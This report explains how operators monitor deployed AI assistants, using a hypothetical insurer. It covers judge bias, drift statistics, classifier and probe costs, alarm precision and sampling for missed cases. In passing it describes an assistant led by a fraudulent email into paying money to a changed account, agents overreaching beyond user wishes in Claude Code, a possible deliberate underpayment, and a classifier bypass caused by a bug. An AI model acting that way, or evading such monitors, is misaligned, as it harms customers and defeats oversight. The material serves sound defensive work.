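Judges agree more with human reviewers when the standard leaves less to interpretation. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge notes on what an agent had to achieve at each stage of its task, and the judge's kappa with a human reviewer was between 0.84 and 0.92. The judge in *RAG-Safety-Bench* compared each response with a summary of the expected unsafe answer, and its kappa was 0.90 to 0.92. In both cases the judge mostly had to check one text against another.

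Judging without such a key is harder for people too. *PsychoSafe* (2026) examined how models refuse requests, using criteria that ranged from concrete to vague. Two human reviewers agreed well on whether a response was a refusal (kappa 0.85) but hardly at all on whether it was psychologically well grounded (0.20). The AI judge also agreed less with the reviewers on the vague criterion, and gave higher marks than either of them. If trained people can't agree on what a criterion means, the judge's score for it doesn't measure much, and the operator should rewrite the criterion before trying another judge.

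A software judge's agreement with human reviewers can be compared with how often the reviewers agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge working from a written list of violations agreed with human reviewers 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while the reviewers agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). Overall agreement can still hide low agreement on particular criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 overall, but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 for individual criteria.

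Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge tends to mark safe responses as unsafe or to miss unsafe ones. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5, now an old model, to judge agents that keep notes from earlier tasks. On 855 responses written with the help of those notes, the judge and a human reviewer agreed 87% of the time. The judge marked 112 safe responses as unsafe and missed only two unsafe ones. A judge that missed 112 unsafe responses and marked two safe ones as unsafe would have the same agreement rate but be far more dangerous to rely on.

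#### Known biases

A bias here is a judge's tendency to change its verdict because of something that should not affect it. Researchers have mostly looked for biases by asking a judge which of two answers is better, then changing one irrelevant feature and asking again.

Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, was one of the first biases that researchers described. Norman and colleagues found that it now depends heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost exactly half the time, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 percentage points away from half. Flash also gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, so an operator who tested only its consistency would have thought it reliable.

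In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The researchers also tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. These cost about a 37th as much as the newer judges and gave more consistent answers, but all eight showed position bias. Emotional tone affected them even more. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

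The evidence on how an answer's length affects a judge's verdict is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two for any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges of combined text and images, found them more sensitive to length than to position. These differences may come from the tasks and instructions as much as from the models, so a correction that works for one judge could make another worse.

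A judge may also favour text it wrote, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. *MM-JudgeBias* found a similar tendency. In *Judging the Judges*, judges did not always favour their own model family. An insurer that uses the same model as assistant and judge should at least compare the judge's results with those of a judge from another company.

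A monitor usually scores one session at a time, so the order of answers can't affect its scores, but tone or length still could. The insurer can test this cheaply by taking sessions that people have already checked, rewriting the assistant's replies to be warmer or longer without changing the advice, and counting how many scores change. It should also score the original sessions twice, as Lukassen and colleagues did, because some scores will differ even when the session is the same.

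### When harmless steps add up to harm

Suppose the insurer's assistant receives an email asking it to change a customer's bank details. It updates the details, looks up the customer's approved claim and pays the money into the new account. A detector that examined these steps one by one would find nothing wrong, because the assistant does each of them many times a day. But if the email came from a fraudster, the assistant has just given away the customer's money. To find evidence of the fraud, the detector would need to examine the order of the steps and the link between them.

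An agent's final reply may not reveal unsafe behaviour either. Naveed and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action, and that its final reply can hide repeated loops or invalid instructions to a tool. In the fraud example, the assistant would truthfully report that it had paid the claim.

To examine the whole sequence, software collects the session's spans in order, writes them out as text with the tool, arguments and result of each step, and passes this to an AI judge. The standard the judge applies has to cover sequences, for example, whether the agent paid money to an account that changed during the session without confirming the change with the customer. If the judge names the steps behind its verdict, a reviewer can go straight to them. Where engineers already know that a combination of steps is dangerous, a fixed rule can catch it at almost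 no cost, for example by holding any payment made within a day after a change of bank details.

Long sessions are harder to check because software must cut up or summarise any trace that doesn't fit into one request to the judge. The change of bank details and the payment may then end up in different pieces, or the summary may leave out the sender's address. Even in ordinary conversations, detectors do worse when the harm builds up gradually. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks. When the attacker started innocently and escalated over several messages, the probe missed 26% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

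A model's written reasoning, if the provider passes it on, can be added to the trace. It might show that the assistant misread £2,400 as £240, or that it knew the right amount and paid less to close the claim sooner. The tool calls would look identical in both cases, but the insurer would need to respond differently. *Chain of Risk* (2026) checked AI judges on a balanced sample of 80 pieces of reasoning and final responses. Judges and people agreed about as well on the reasoning (kappa 0.71) as on the responses (0.74), and somewhat better than people agreed with each other. This is encouraging evidence that judges can recognise unsafe content in the reasoning, but models may not write down everything that affects what they do.

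### Statistical tests for drift

The detectors described so far examine individual sessions. A drift test compares a large group of recent sessions with a group from a reference period and measures how much they differ in features such as the type of request, the length of the replies or the share of claims that the assistant closes.

A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. Software sorts the sessions into categories, works out the share in each and calculates

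PSI = Σ (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive when a category grows and negative when it shrinks, so every change adds to the total. By custom, operators treat 0.1 as the first warning level.

Suppose that 70% of the insurer's sessions in the reference period were questions about cover, 20% were policy changes and 10% were claims. After a stormy month, the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%.

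| Request type | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about cover | 70% | 60% | 0.0154 |
| Changes to a policy | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| Claims | 10% | 15% | 0.0203 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.047 |

The result is less than half the warning level, although claims, the riskiest type, have grown by half. If the rate of unsafe sessions within each type stays the same, the insurer's unsafe sessions will rise from 50 to 65 a day. PSI doesn't account for risk, so a shift towards dangerous requests counts the same as an equal shift towards harmless ones.

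The PSI can just as easily give a false alarm. If the shares moved to 85%, 10% and 5%, the PSI would be about 0.13 and would set off a warning, even though the number of unsafe sessions had fallen to about 35 a day. If the model's provider released an update that gave worse advice on claims, the PSI would be zero because the mix of requests would not have changed. Drift is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. Even a test that tracked the assistant's actual error rate would show no drift if the assistant had been equally unsafe in the reference period.

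Some operators use a significance test instead, which estimates how likely a difference this large would be if nothing had really changed. With 100,000 sessions a day, a rise in claims from 10.0% to 10.3% would count as significant at the usual 5% level. The test can show that a tiny change is real, but it doesn't measure whether the change is important.

Naveed and colleagues found that drift in a system's inputs was among the properties monitored most often in their 94 sources. Only two sources covered monitoring for changes in the relationship between inputs and correct outcomes, which is closer to what an insurer needs to know. Measuring those changes requires somebody to establish the correct outcomes, whereas software can count request types on its own.

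### Acting before the harm or after it

A detector can prevent harm only if it finishes before the harm happens. A rule, classifier or probe that checks the customer's request can act before the model writes anything. One that checks the reply as it appears can cut it short, although the customer will already have seen the beginning. An AI judge that needs the complete reply can prevent harm only if the operator holds the reply back while the judge checks it. This can delay a chat assistant's reply by several seconds, so operators often run judges after the reply has been sent.

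To stop an agent from taking an unsafe action, a check has to run after the model asks for a tool and before the tool does anything. In the session with the wrong payment, the payment tool finished after 5.4 seconds and the model finished its message to the customer after 9.1 seconds. A judge that waited for the message would have been almost four seconds too late to stop the payment.

Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, argues that agents need software that watches a task as it unfolds and can change its course, because recording a failure does not repair it. But a check in the middle of a task can use only the steps taken so far. After the change of bank details, the assistant has not yet paid anybody, and a system that stopped every such change would be unusable. Operators can intervene early only in actions that are hard to undo, and review whole sessions later. Drift tests have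 to wait until there are enough sessions to compare.

Stopping an unsafe reply early also depends on the software around the classifier. During Anthropic's first tests, one participant appeared to have found a way past the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

### What real-time detection costs

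Srikumar and Nguyen warned that real-time classifiers could add more than 20% to the cost of running a model. They were referring to Anthropic's first version, which Sharma and colleagues found required 23.7% more computation. The exchange classifier was safer but used about 50% more computation than the system it replaced.

Anthropic reduced the computation required by running two detectors in sequence. The first, which needs less computation, reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a better one. If the first detector uses *c*₁ of computation per exchange, the second uses *c*₂, and a share *f* of exchanges reaches the second, the average per exchange is *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂. In the first such system, *c*₁ was about a third of *c*₂ and *f* was about 10%, so the average was about 0.43 × *c*₂. The first detector accounted for 77% of that average, so further savings had to come mainly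 from it.

Probes made this possible. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that a detector that reused the model's own computation, and added only one layer's worth, slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25%. Anthropic advises caution until attackers have had a chance to adapt to the new design. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues later tried on a month of live traffic, a probe read every exchange with almost no extra computation and passed on about 5.5% of them. This reduced the average computation per exchange to roughly 0.055 × *c*₂, an eighth of the earlier figure.

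| Anthropic's system | Computing cost, first row = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

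The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the computation the older system added, not of the computation needed to run the model. If the older system added about 24%, the new one adds a little under 1%, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the comparison in the table starts from 0.073%, and the final system's refusal rate is slightly higher than those of the two before it. The evidence for the savings in computation is much stronger than the evidence for the drop in refusals.

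These figures cover one family of dangers at a company that can read its own model's activations. An insurer with a rented model would have to build its first stage from rules or a small classifier. According to Kramár and colleagues, checking every interaction with a second model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost. If the first stage passed 5.5% of the insurer's sessions to the second model, the added cost would be about 5.5%. But the second model would never read the other 94,500 sessions a day, so it couldn't catch any unsafe session that the first stage missed. Anthropic set its first-stage threshold low enough to pass on the vast majority of the attacks it had already collected. To do the same, the insurer would first need a collection of its own unsafe sessions.

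## From alarms to an estimate of how often things go wrong

Suppose the insurer runs one detector over all 100,000 of its daily sessions. The detector marks 90% of unsafe sessions (its sensitivity) and wrongly marks 1% of safe ones (its false-positive rate). It raises about 1,045 alarms that day, although only 50 sessions were unsafe.

### Why most alarms are wrong

| | Unsafe sessions | Safe sessions | All sessions |
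| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 45 | about 1,000 | about 1,045 |
| No alarm | 5 | about 98,950 | about 98,955 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 45 divided by 1,045, or 4.3%. It is low because safe sessions outnumber unsafe ones by about 2,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe sessions produces far more false alarms than correct ones. If one session in ten were unsafe, the same detector would have a precision of 91%. Precision therefore depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of sessions that are unsafe. If the detector's error rates are the same for every kind of session, about 22% of the insurer's alarms on claims will be right, compared with less than 2% of those on general enquiries, so a reviewer with limited time should start with claims.

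Much better detectors have the same problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that uses a language model to estimate how often users see posts that break the site's rules. They calculate that if one view in 1,000 is of such a post, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false.

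Test results can make alarms look more reliable than they would be in live use, because test sets usually contain far more unsafe examples than live traffic does. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a defence against attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads. When the full defence refused a request without asking a person, it was right 95.3% of the time, but about 70% of the 5,000 test records were attacks. If only one request in 2,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1 in 200 of these refusals would be right.

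A safe session is also more likely to trigger a false alarm if the detector checks each step separately. With six steps, a false-positive rate of 1% per step and independent errors, about 5.9% of safe sessions would get at least one alarm. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same sessions, which lowers this share a little. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 5% of an agent's harmless calls. If errors were independent, about 69% of episodes would have been flagged, but the actual figure was 59%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that operators deal with false alarms per task, while researchers usually test monitors on separate rows of data. A monitor can therefore rank examples well by risk and still raise more false alarms than an operator can handle.

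### Adding a second detector

The insurer can pass the first detector's alarms to a slower, more thorough one. Suppose the second detector keeps 90% of the right alarms and 5% of the wrong ones. About 40 right and 50 wrong alarms remain, so precision rises to about 45%. The operator then has about 90 sessions to read instead of 1,045. But the two detectors together miss nine or ten unsafe sessions a day, compared with five for the first alone.

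If the insurer measured the second detector's error rates on ordinary sessions, this calculation assumes that the two detectors err independently, so a safe session wrongly marked by the first is no more likely than any other safe session to be wrongly marked by the second. This assumption can easily be wrong. If both detectors react to any mention of water near electricity, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. If it kept half of the false alarms, 500 would remain alongside the 40 correct ones, and precision would be about 7.4%. The insurer can avoid this assumption by measuring the second detector on sessions that the first has already marked.

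Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a two-stage detector in a released product. Claude Code is a programming agent, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks its actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

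| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic's second stage therefore kept about 89% of the right flags and 5% of the wrong ones, almost the same as the insurer's. Both stages use the same model and input, with a different final instruction, so their errors are probably not independent. But Anthropic measured the two stages together, so its figures don't assume independence. The miss rate is much less certain than the rate of wrongly blocked actions because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

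These rates alone aren't enough to calculate precision, the share of blocks that are correct, because Anthropic does not report how often actions are dangerous. If one action in 2,000 were dangerous, about 9% of the blocks would be correct.

Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), comes closer to a precision figure from live use. The company had a model grade sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The model checked for harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, caused by actions the user had not explicitly requested. Such harm appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves. The insurer's 4.3% lies between these figures. Anthropic's figures are not strictly precisions,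 because the monitoring may have been right to flag some of the other sessions for less serious harm.

Precision can't be calculated when a detector raises no alarms, because that would mean dividing by zero. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a detector that ran in a live agent system for 12 days, under rules the researchers had fixed in advance, and raised no alarms. It therefore raised no false alarms, but the result doesn't show whether the system had no faults or the detector missed them.

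### Correcting the alarm rate

The insurer can estimate how often things go wrong without checking every alarm, if it knows the detector's error rates. Alarms come partly from unsafe sessions and partly from safe ones:

alarm rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

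Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. For the insurer, it gives

(0.010445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.000445 / 0.89 = 0.0005

which is 1 in 2,000, or 50 sessions a day.

This is the correct answer, but only because the insurer used exactly the right false-positive rate. Had it used 0.9% instead of 1%, it would have estimated about 162 unsafe sessions a day from the same alarms. With 1.1%, the estimate would have been about −62, which is impossible. The formula subtracts about 1,000 expected false alarms from 1,045 total alarms, so a small percentage error in the expected number can exceed the difference. To measure the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, at 95% confidence, the insurer's staff would have to check about 38,000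 safe sessions.

Adding the second detector makes the corrected estimate depend much less on knowing the exact false-positive rate. Together, the two detectors have a sensitivity of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. If the real false-positive rate is a tenth lower than the insurer believes, the estimate rises only from 50 to 56.

Common problems are also easier to estimate. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a detector that found security weaknesses in 26.1% of the "skills" (add-on packages for AI agents) it scanned. The correction changed this to 26.5%. Even if the detector's false-positive rate had been a tenth lower, the estimate would have risen only to about 27%.

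When a problem is rare, the estimate of how often it occurs can depend heavily on the method used. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to search 2,977 UK police incident logs for signs that somebody was vulnerable. Adjusting the results using a sample that people had checked lowered the estimate for every type of vulnerability, and the margins of error stayed wide, especially for the rarer types. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

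Pinterest normally shows its staff the uncorrected rate. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction only once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The insurer's false-positive rate is 96% of its alarm rate, so its uncorrected count would be almost useless as an estimate of harm.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1. If a detector flagged the same share of safe and unsafe sessions, the sum would be exactly 1. Its alarms would then contain no information about the true rate, and the formula would divide by zero.

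The error rates must also come from sessions like the ones being measured. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) recommends the correction only where the checked examples are representative and numerous enough. After changing the assistant's model, an operator can keep using the old error rates only if the detector makes mistakes equally often on the new model's replies. A provider's update could easily change the insurer's false-positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point, which is enough to change the estimate from 50 unsafe sessions to 162.

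### Finding the cases that raised no alarm

The correction also requires the detector's sensitivity, which nobody can learn from alarms alone. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, its automatic pass-or-fail check raised no alarms, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. Applying the correction to an alarm rate of zero gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is.

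In this case the software had recorded many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the customer's basket or in the step that confirms an order. It could score only understanding of the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use those scores, because its developers had connected it only to technical failures and a few fixed rules. An operator who saw only the check's results would have seen no sign of these faults.

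To estimate how many unsafe sessions a detector misses, people have to read some of the sessions it did not mark. The insurer has about 98,955 of these a day, of which five are unsafe. If its staff read 1,000 at random and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95% confidence only that the detector misses no more than about 297 unsafe sessions a day. That is nearly six times the real daily total of unsafe sessions, marked and unmarked. The limit is this high because, even if 0.3% of the unmarked sessions were unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of sessions checked. Reading 10,000 sessions and finding nothing would lower the limit to about 30 missed sessions a day.

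Stratified sampling can find more missed cases with the same effort. Staff divide the unmarked sessions into groups, or strata, and check a larger share of the groups they consider riskier. Suppose four of the five missed cases are among the 2,000 sessions that scored just below the detector's threshold. If staff read 500 of those sessions and 500 of the rest, they will find about one missed case a day. With a simple random sample of 1,000, they would find one about every 20 days.

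The staff then have to weight each unsafe session they find by the number of sessions it represents. They read a quarter of the near misses, so each unsafe session found there counts as four, while one found among the rest counts as about 194. Without these weights, the high rate in the riskiest group would inflate the insurer's estimate for all unmarked sessions.

Concentrating on the near misses leaves the other sessions less thoroughly checked. If staff find no missed cases among those other sessions for a week, there could still be up to about 83 a day. If they had instead spread all 7,000 of the week's checks at random across the unmarked sessions and found none, the upper limit for all unmarked sessions would have been about 42 a day. Stratified sampling therefore helps most when the operator has good reason to think it knows where the missed cases are.

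Pinterest uses a more gradual version of this method. Its software gives each post a chance of selection that increases with its views and a risk score but is never zero. For the same number of checks, using the risk score produced samples with 6 to 11 times as large a share of rule-breaking posts. But relying on the score too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the score made the margin of error 46% narrower than ignoring it did. With extreme use, the margin was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate use, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the estimate.

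### Detecting a change

For some decisions, whether unsafe sessions are increasing matters more to the insurer than their exact number. The alarm count varies by chance even when nothing has changed. Its standard deviation, the typical size of this variation, is roughly the square root of the count. If unsafe sessions doubled to 100 a day, the two arrangements would respond as follows.

| | Normal alarms a day | Standard deviation | Extra alarms if harm doubles | Size of the rise |
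| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First detector | about 1,045 | 32 | about 45 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| Both detectors | about 90 | 9.5 | about 40 | 4.3 standard deviations |

If the operator's software sends an alert when the count is three standard deviations above normal, its chance of detecting the doubling on the first day is about 6% with one detector and about 85% with both. Almost all of the improvement comes from removing false alarms, because their random variation hides the change.

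Averaging the count over seven days divides the noise by about 2.6. The first detector's rise would then be about 3.6 standard deviations, but the operator would have to wait a week to see it. Pinterest's system compares weekly averages and can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5%, using between 10,000 and 100,000 AI-labelled posts a day. Dobi and colleagues treat such figures as a best case, because errors on neighbouring days are often related, so averaging removes less of them.

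Alarms may also increase because the detector is making more mistakes. If customers started asking different questions and the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.1%, the insurer would get about 100 extra alarms a day, more than twice as many as a doubling of harm would produce. For this reason, Pinterest staff don't accept a sudden increase as real until the system has labeled the same sample again and experts have checked the posts that contributed most to the rise.

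Testing every day adds false alerts. A daily test at the usual 5% significance level will produce about 18 false alerts a year even if nothing changes. If the insurer tests 20 different counts a day, it can expect about one false alert every day.

The simplest solution is to divide the permitted error among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alert in a week below 5%, the insurer has to limit the chance for each of its 140 tests to about 0.036%, which requires a rise of about 3.4 standard deviations to trigger an alert. A doubling of harm would normally exceed this limit with both detectors, but not with the first alone. Another method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up each day's excess over an expected level, so a small rise that lasts will eventually trigger an alert. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the field's open questions.

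### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends partly on how many alarms people can read. If a reviewer can read 30 sessions a day, the insurer needs 35 reviewers for the first detector's alarms and about three for the alarms that remain after the second detector.

Keeping false alarms to a manageable number can mean missing most of the harm. In one test, *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* set the probe's threshold to halt at most one in twenty of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak information. The probe then caught only 26% of the leaking episodes by the first leak. An operator with too few reviewers can instead keep all the alarms and choose which to read first. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes a way to rank alarms for human review without cancelling any of them.

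Some methods choose the threshold to meet a stated limit on errors. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses one such method, risk control, which can guarantee a maximum rate of either false alarms or missed cases. The guarantee holds only if live sessions resemble the examples used to set the threshold. A guarantee on false alarms also limits the share of safe sessions that get an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. An insurer with a guaranteed false-positive rate of 1% could still find that 96% of its alarms were false.

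Costs provide another basis for the decision. Suppose reviewing an alarm costs £10 and catching an unsafe session saves an average of £1,000. An alarm is then worth reading if it has at least a 1% chance of being right. The first detector's alarms meet that threshold on average, since 4.3% of them are right. But the second detector would discard about 954 of them, of which only four or five are right. Reading those 954 would cost about £9,540 and save about £4,500.

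The insurer should therefore look at the precision of the extra alarms, not the average precision of all the alarms. If catching an unsafe session saves £1,000, the discarded alarms are not worth reading. They would be worth reading if it saved more than about £2,100, and an insurer whose assistant might send a customer into a flooded kitchen with live electricity would probably value catching an unsafe session at much more than that.

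## Finding problems nobody listed in advance

Adjusting a threshold helps only with harms that a detector already covers. Suppose the insurer's assistant starts telling customers with rejected claims that they have missed the deadline to appeal, when they still have weeks left. Neither a rule about payments nor a classifier for household dangers will catch this. To find a fault like this, the insurer needs software that groups sessions by what happened in them, so that a person can look through the groups for anything strange.

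Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find problems nobody listed in advance in conversations with Claude. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe how the tool works, including most of the instructions it gives to its models. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

### How Clio groups conversations

1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Software can count some facets directly, such as the number of messages. For others, a small language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. It answers in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
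2. **Make embeddings.** Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "asked how to appeal a rejection" ends up close to "wanted to challenge a refused claim".
3. **Form clusters.** An algorithm called *k*-means starts with *k* centre points and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
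4. **Name the clusters.** A larger language model reads 50 random summaries from inside a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words that sets the cluster apart from its neighbours.
5. **Remove small or identifying groups.** Software drops clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information.
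6. **Build a hierarchy.** A model proposes broader categories, puts each cluster into the best match and renames the categories to fit their contents. An analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and open thousands of narrower ones.

Tamkin and colleagues keep *k* secret, because people running many accounts could use it to work out how much they can do before their activity forms a separate cluster. They estimate a cost of about $49, at 2024 prices, to process 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each. The insurer handles 100,000 sessions a day, but traces of an agent's work are often much longer than 1,000 tokens.

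### How accurate the clusters are

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 ordinary topics. They gave Clio the list of topics and measured how often it assigned a conversation to the right one. Its accuracy was 94%, compared with 5% for guessing, and stayed above 92% in all 15 languages tested. On a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, accuracy was 84%.

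This tested sorting more than discovery, since the correct topics were on the list. Each topic also had about 1,000 conversations, or 5% of the total. If all 32 of the insurer's unsafe claims sessions involved the wrong appeal deadline, they would make up only 0.3% of a day's claims.

Staff also checked Clio's work on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. The most common fault in the summaries was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation that covered several topics.

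### What Anthropic found

Clio helped Anthropic find misuse that was invisible in any single conversation. In one large cluster, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed the accounts. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio also helped staff find accounts reselling access to Claude. People investigated each case before Anthropic acted, because the company does not ban accounts based on clusters alone.

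Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its existing detectors. A model scored 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the detectors had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the detectors often flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and missed translations of sexually explicit text. An insurer could use this method to find whole types of missed cases without reading sessions at random, but would not find a type that both the detectors and the scoring model overlook.

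Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what users intend. A request for a list of a company's employees looks the same whether it comes from a recruiter or a fraudster. Clio also doesn't show what people do after the conversation. Finding no harmful cluster doesn't prove there was no harm, and the researchers warn against relying on Clio to find rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

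### Summaries of summaries

An analyst can see some harms only by looking at everything one user has done. When Claude operates a computer, a click on a website may be part of a developer's test or of a scheme to collect money for fake advertising clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tries to tell the two apart.

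A language model first summarises each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images to a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one request, so a model can then write a report on the overall pattern, usually across a single user's interactions. The report includes a level of harm, which determines whether a person should review it, and cites the interactions behind its conclusions. The model has a list of known harms and instructions to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover.

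Staff compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals. They rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm, counting summaries with minor faults as good enough. The reports on whole patterns were harder to check. Reviewers read the report first and opened the underlying interactions only if they agreed it suggested a violation. This method can catch false alarms but would probably miss any harm the report left out. Sumers and colleagues say the worst misuse they found, excluding activity by known testers, was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces.

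For the insurer, this method could connect a conversation about an appeal deadline with the same customer's complaint a week later. Clio would probably put the two in different clusters.

### Searching agent traces

Engineers can also ask their own questions about a collection of traces. Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, is for agent traces that are too long to read. Some are hundreds of thousands of tokens long, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a procedure in which a language model reads each trace separately and answers a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. A further step groups the answers by cause.

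Docent's main workflow used to be searching and clustering. According to Transluce's *Search and clustering*, Transluce now recommends having a coding agent plan the whole investigation instead. In an example from Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the agent keeps dividing failures into smaller groups until each is specific enough for a developer to fix. "Wrong information about appeals" might become "counts the deadline from the date of the claim instead of the date of the rejection". Transluce suggests refining an AI judge to count how often a new behaviour occurs once an engineer has found it.

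*3b1b Talent*, a jobs page from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, includes Transluce's account of one such investigation. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks on a computer's command line. Using Docent, Transluce found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and attributed the lower score to this. Judged by its score alone, the newer model would have seemed less capable. However, these were test runs, and it is easier to find a cause when a lower score has already shown that something is wrong.

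### Studies of real use

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its users. The groups received clusters and percentages but not the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) gives their early results.

| Research group | Sample, April to May 2026 | Early findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | Over half involved handing Claude a consequential task; in nearly three quarters, people set the direction |
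| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | People were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed |
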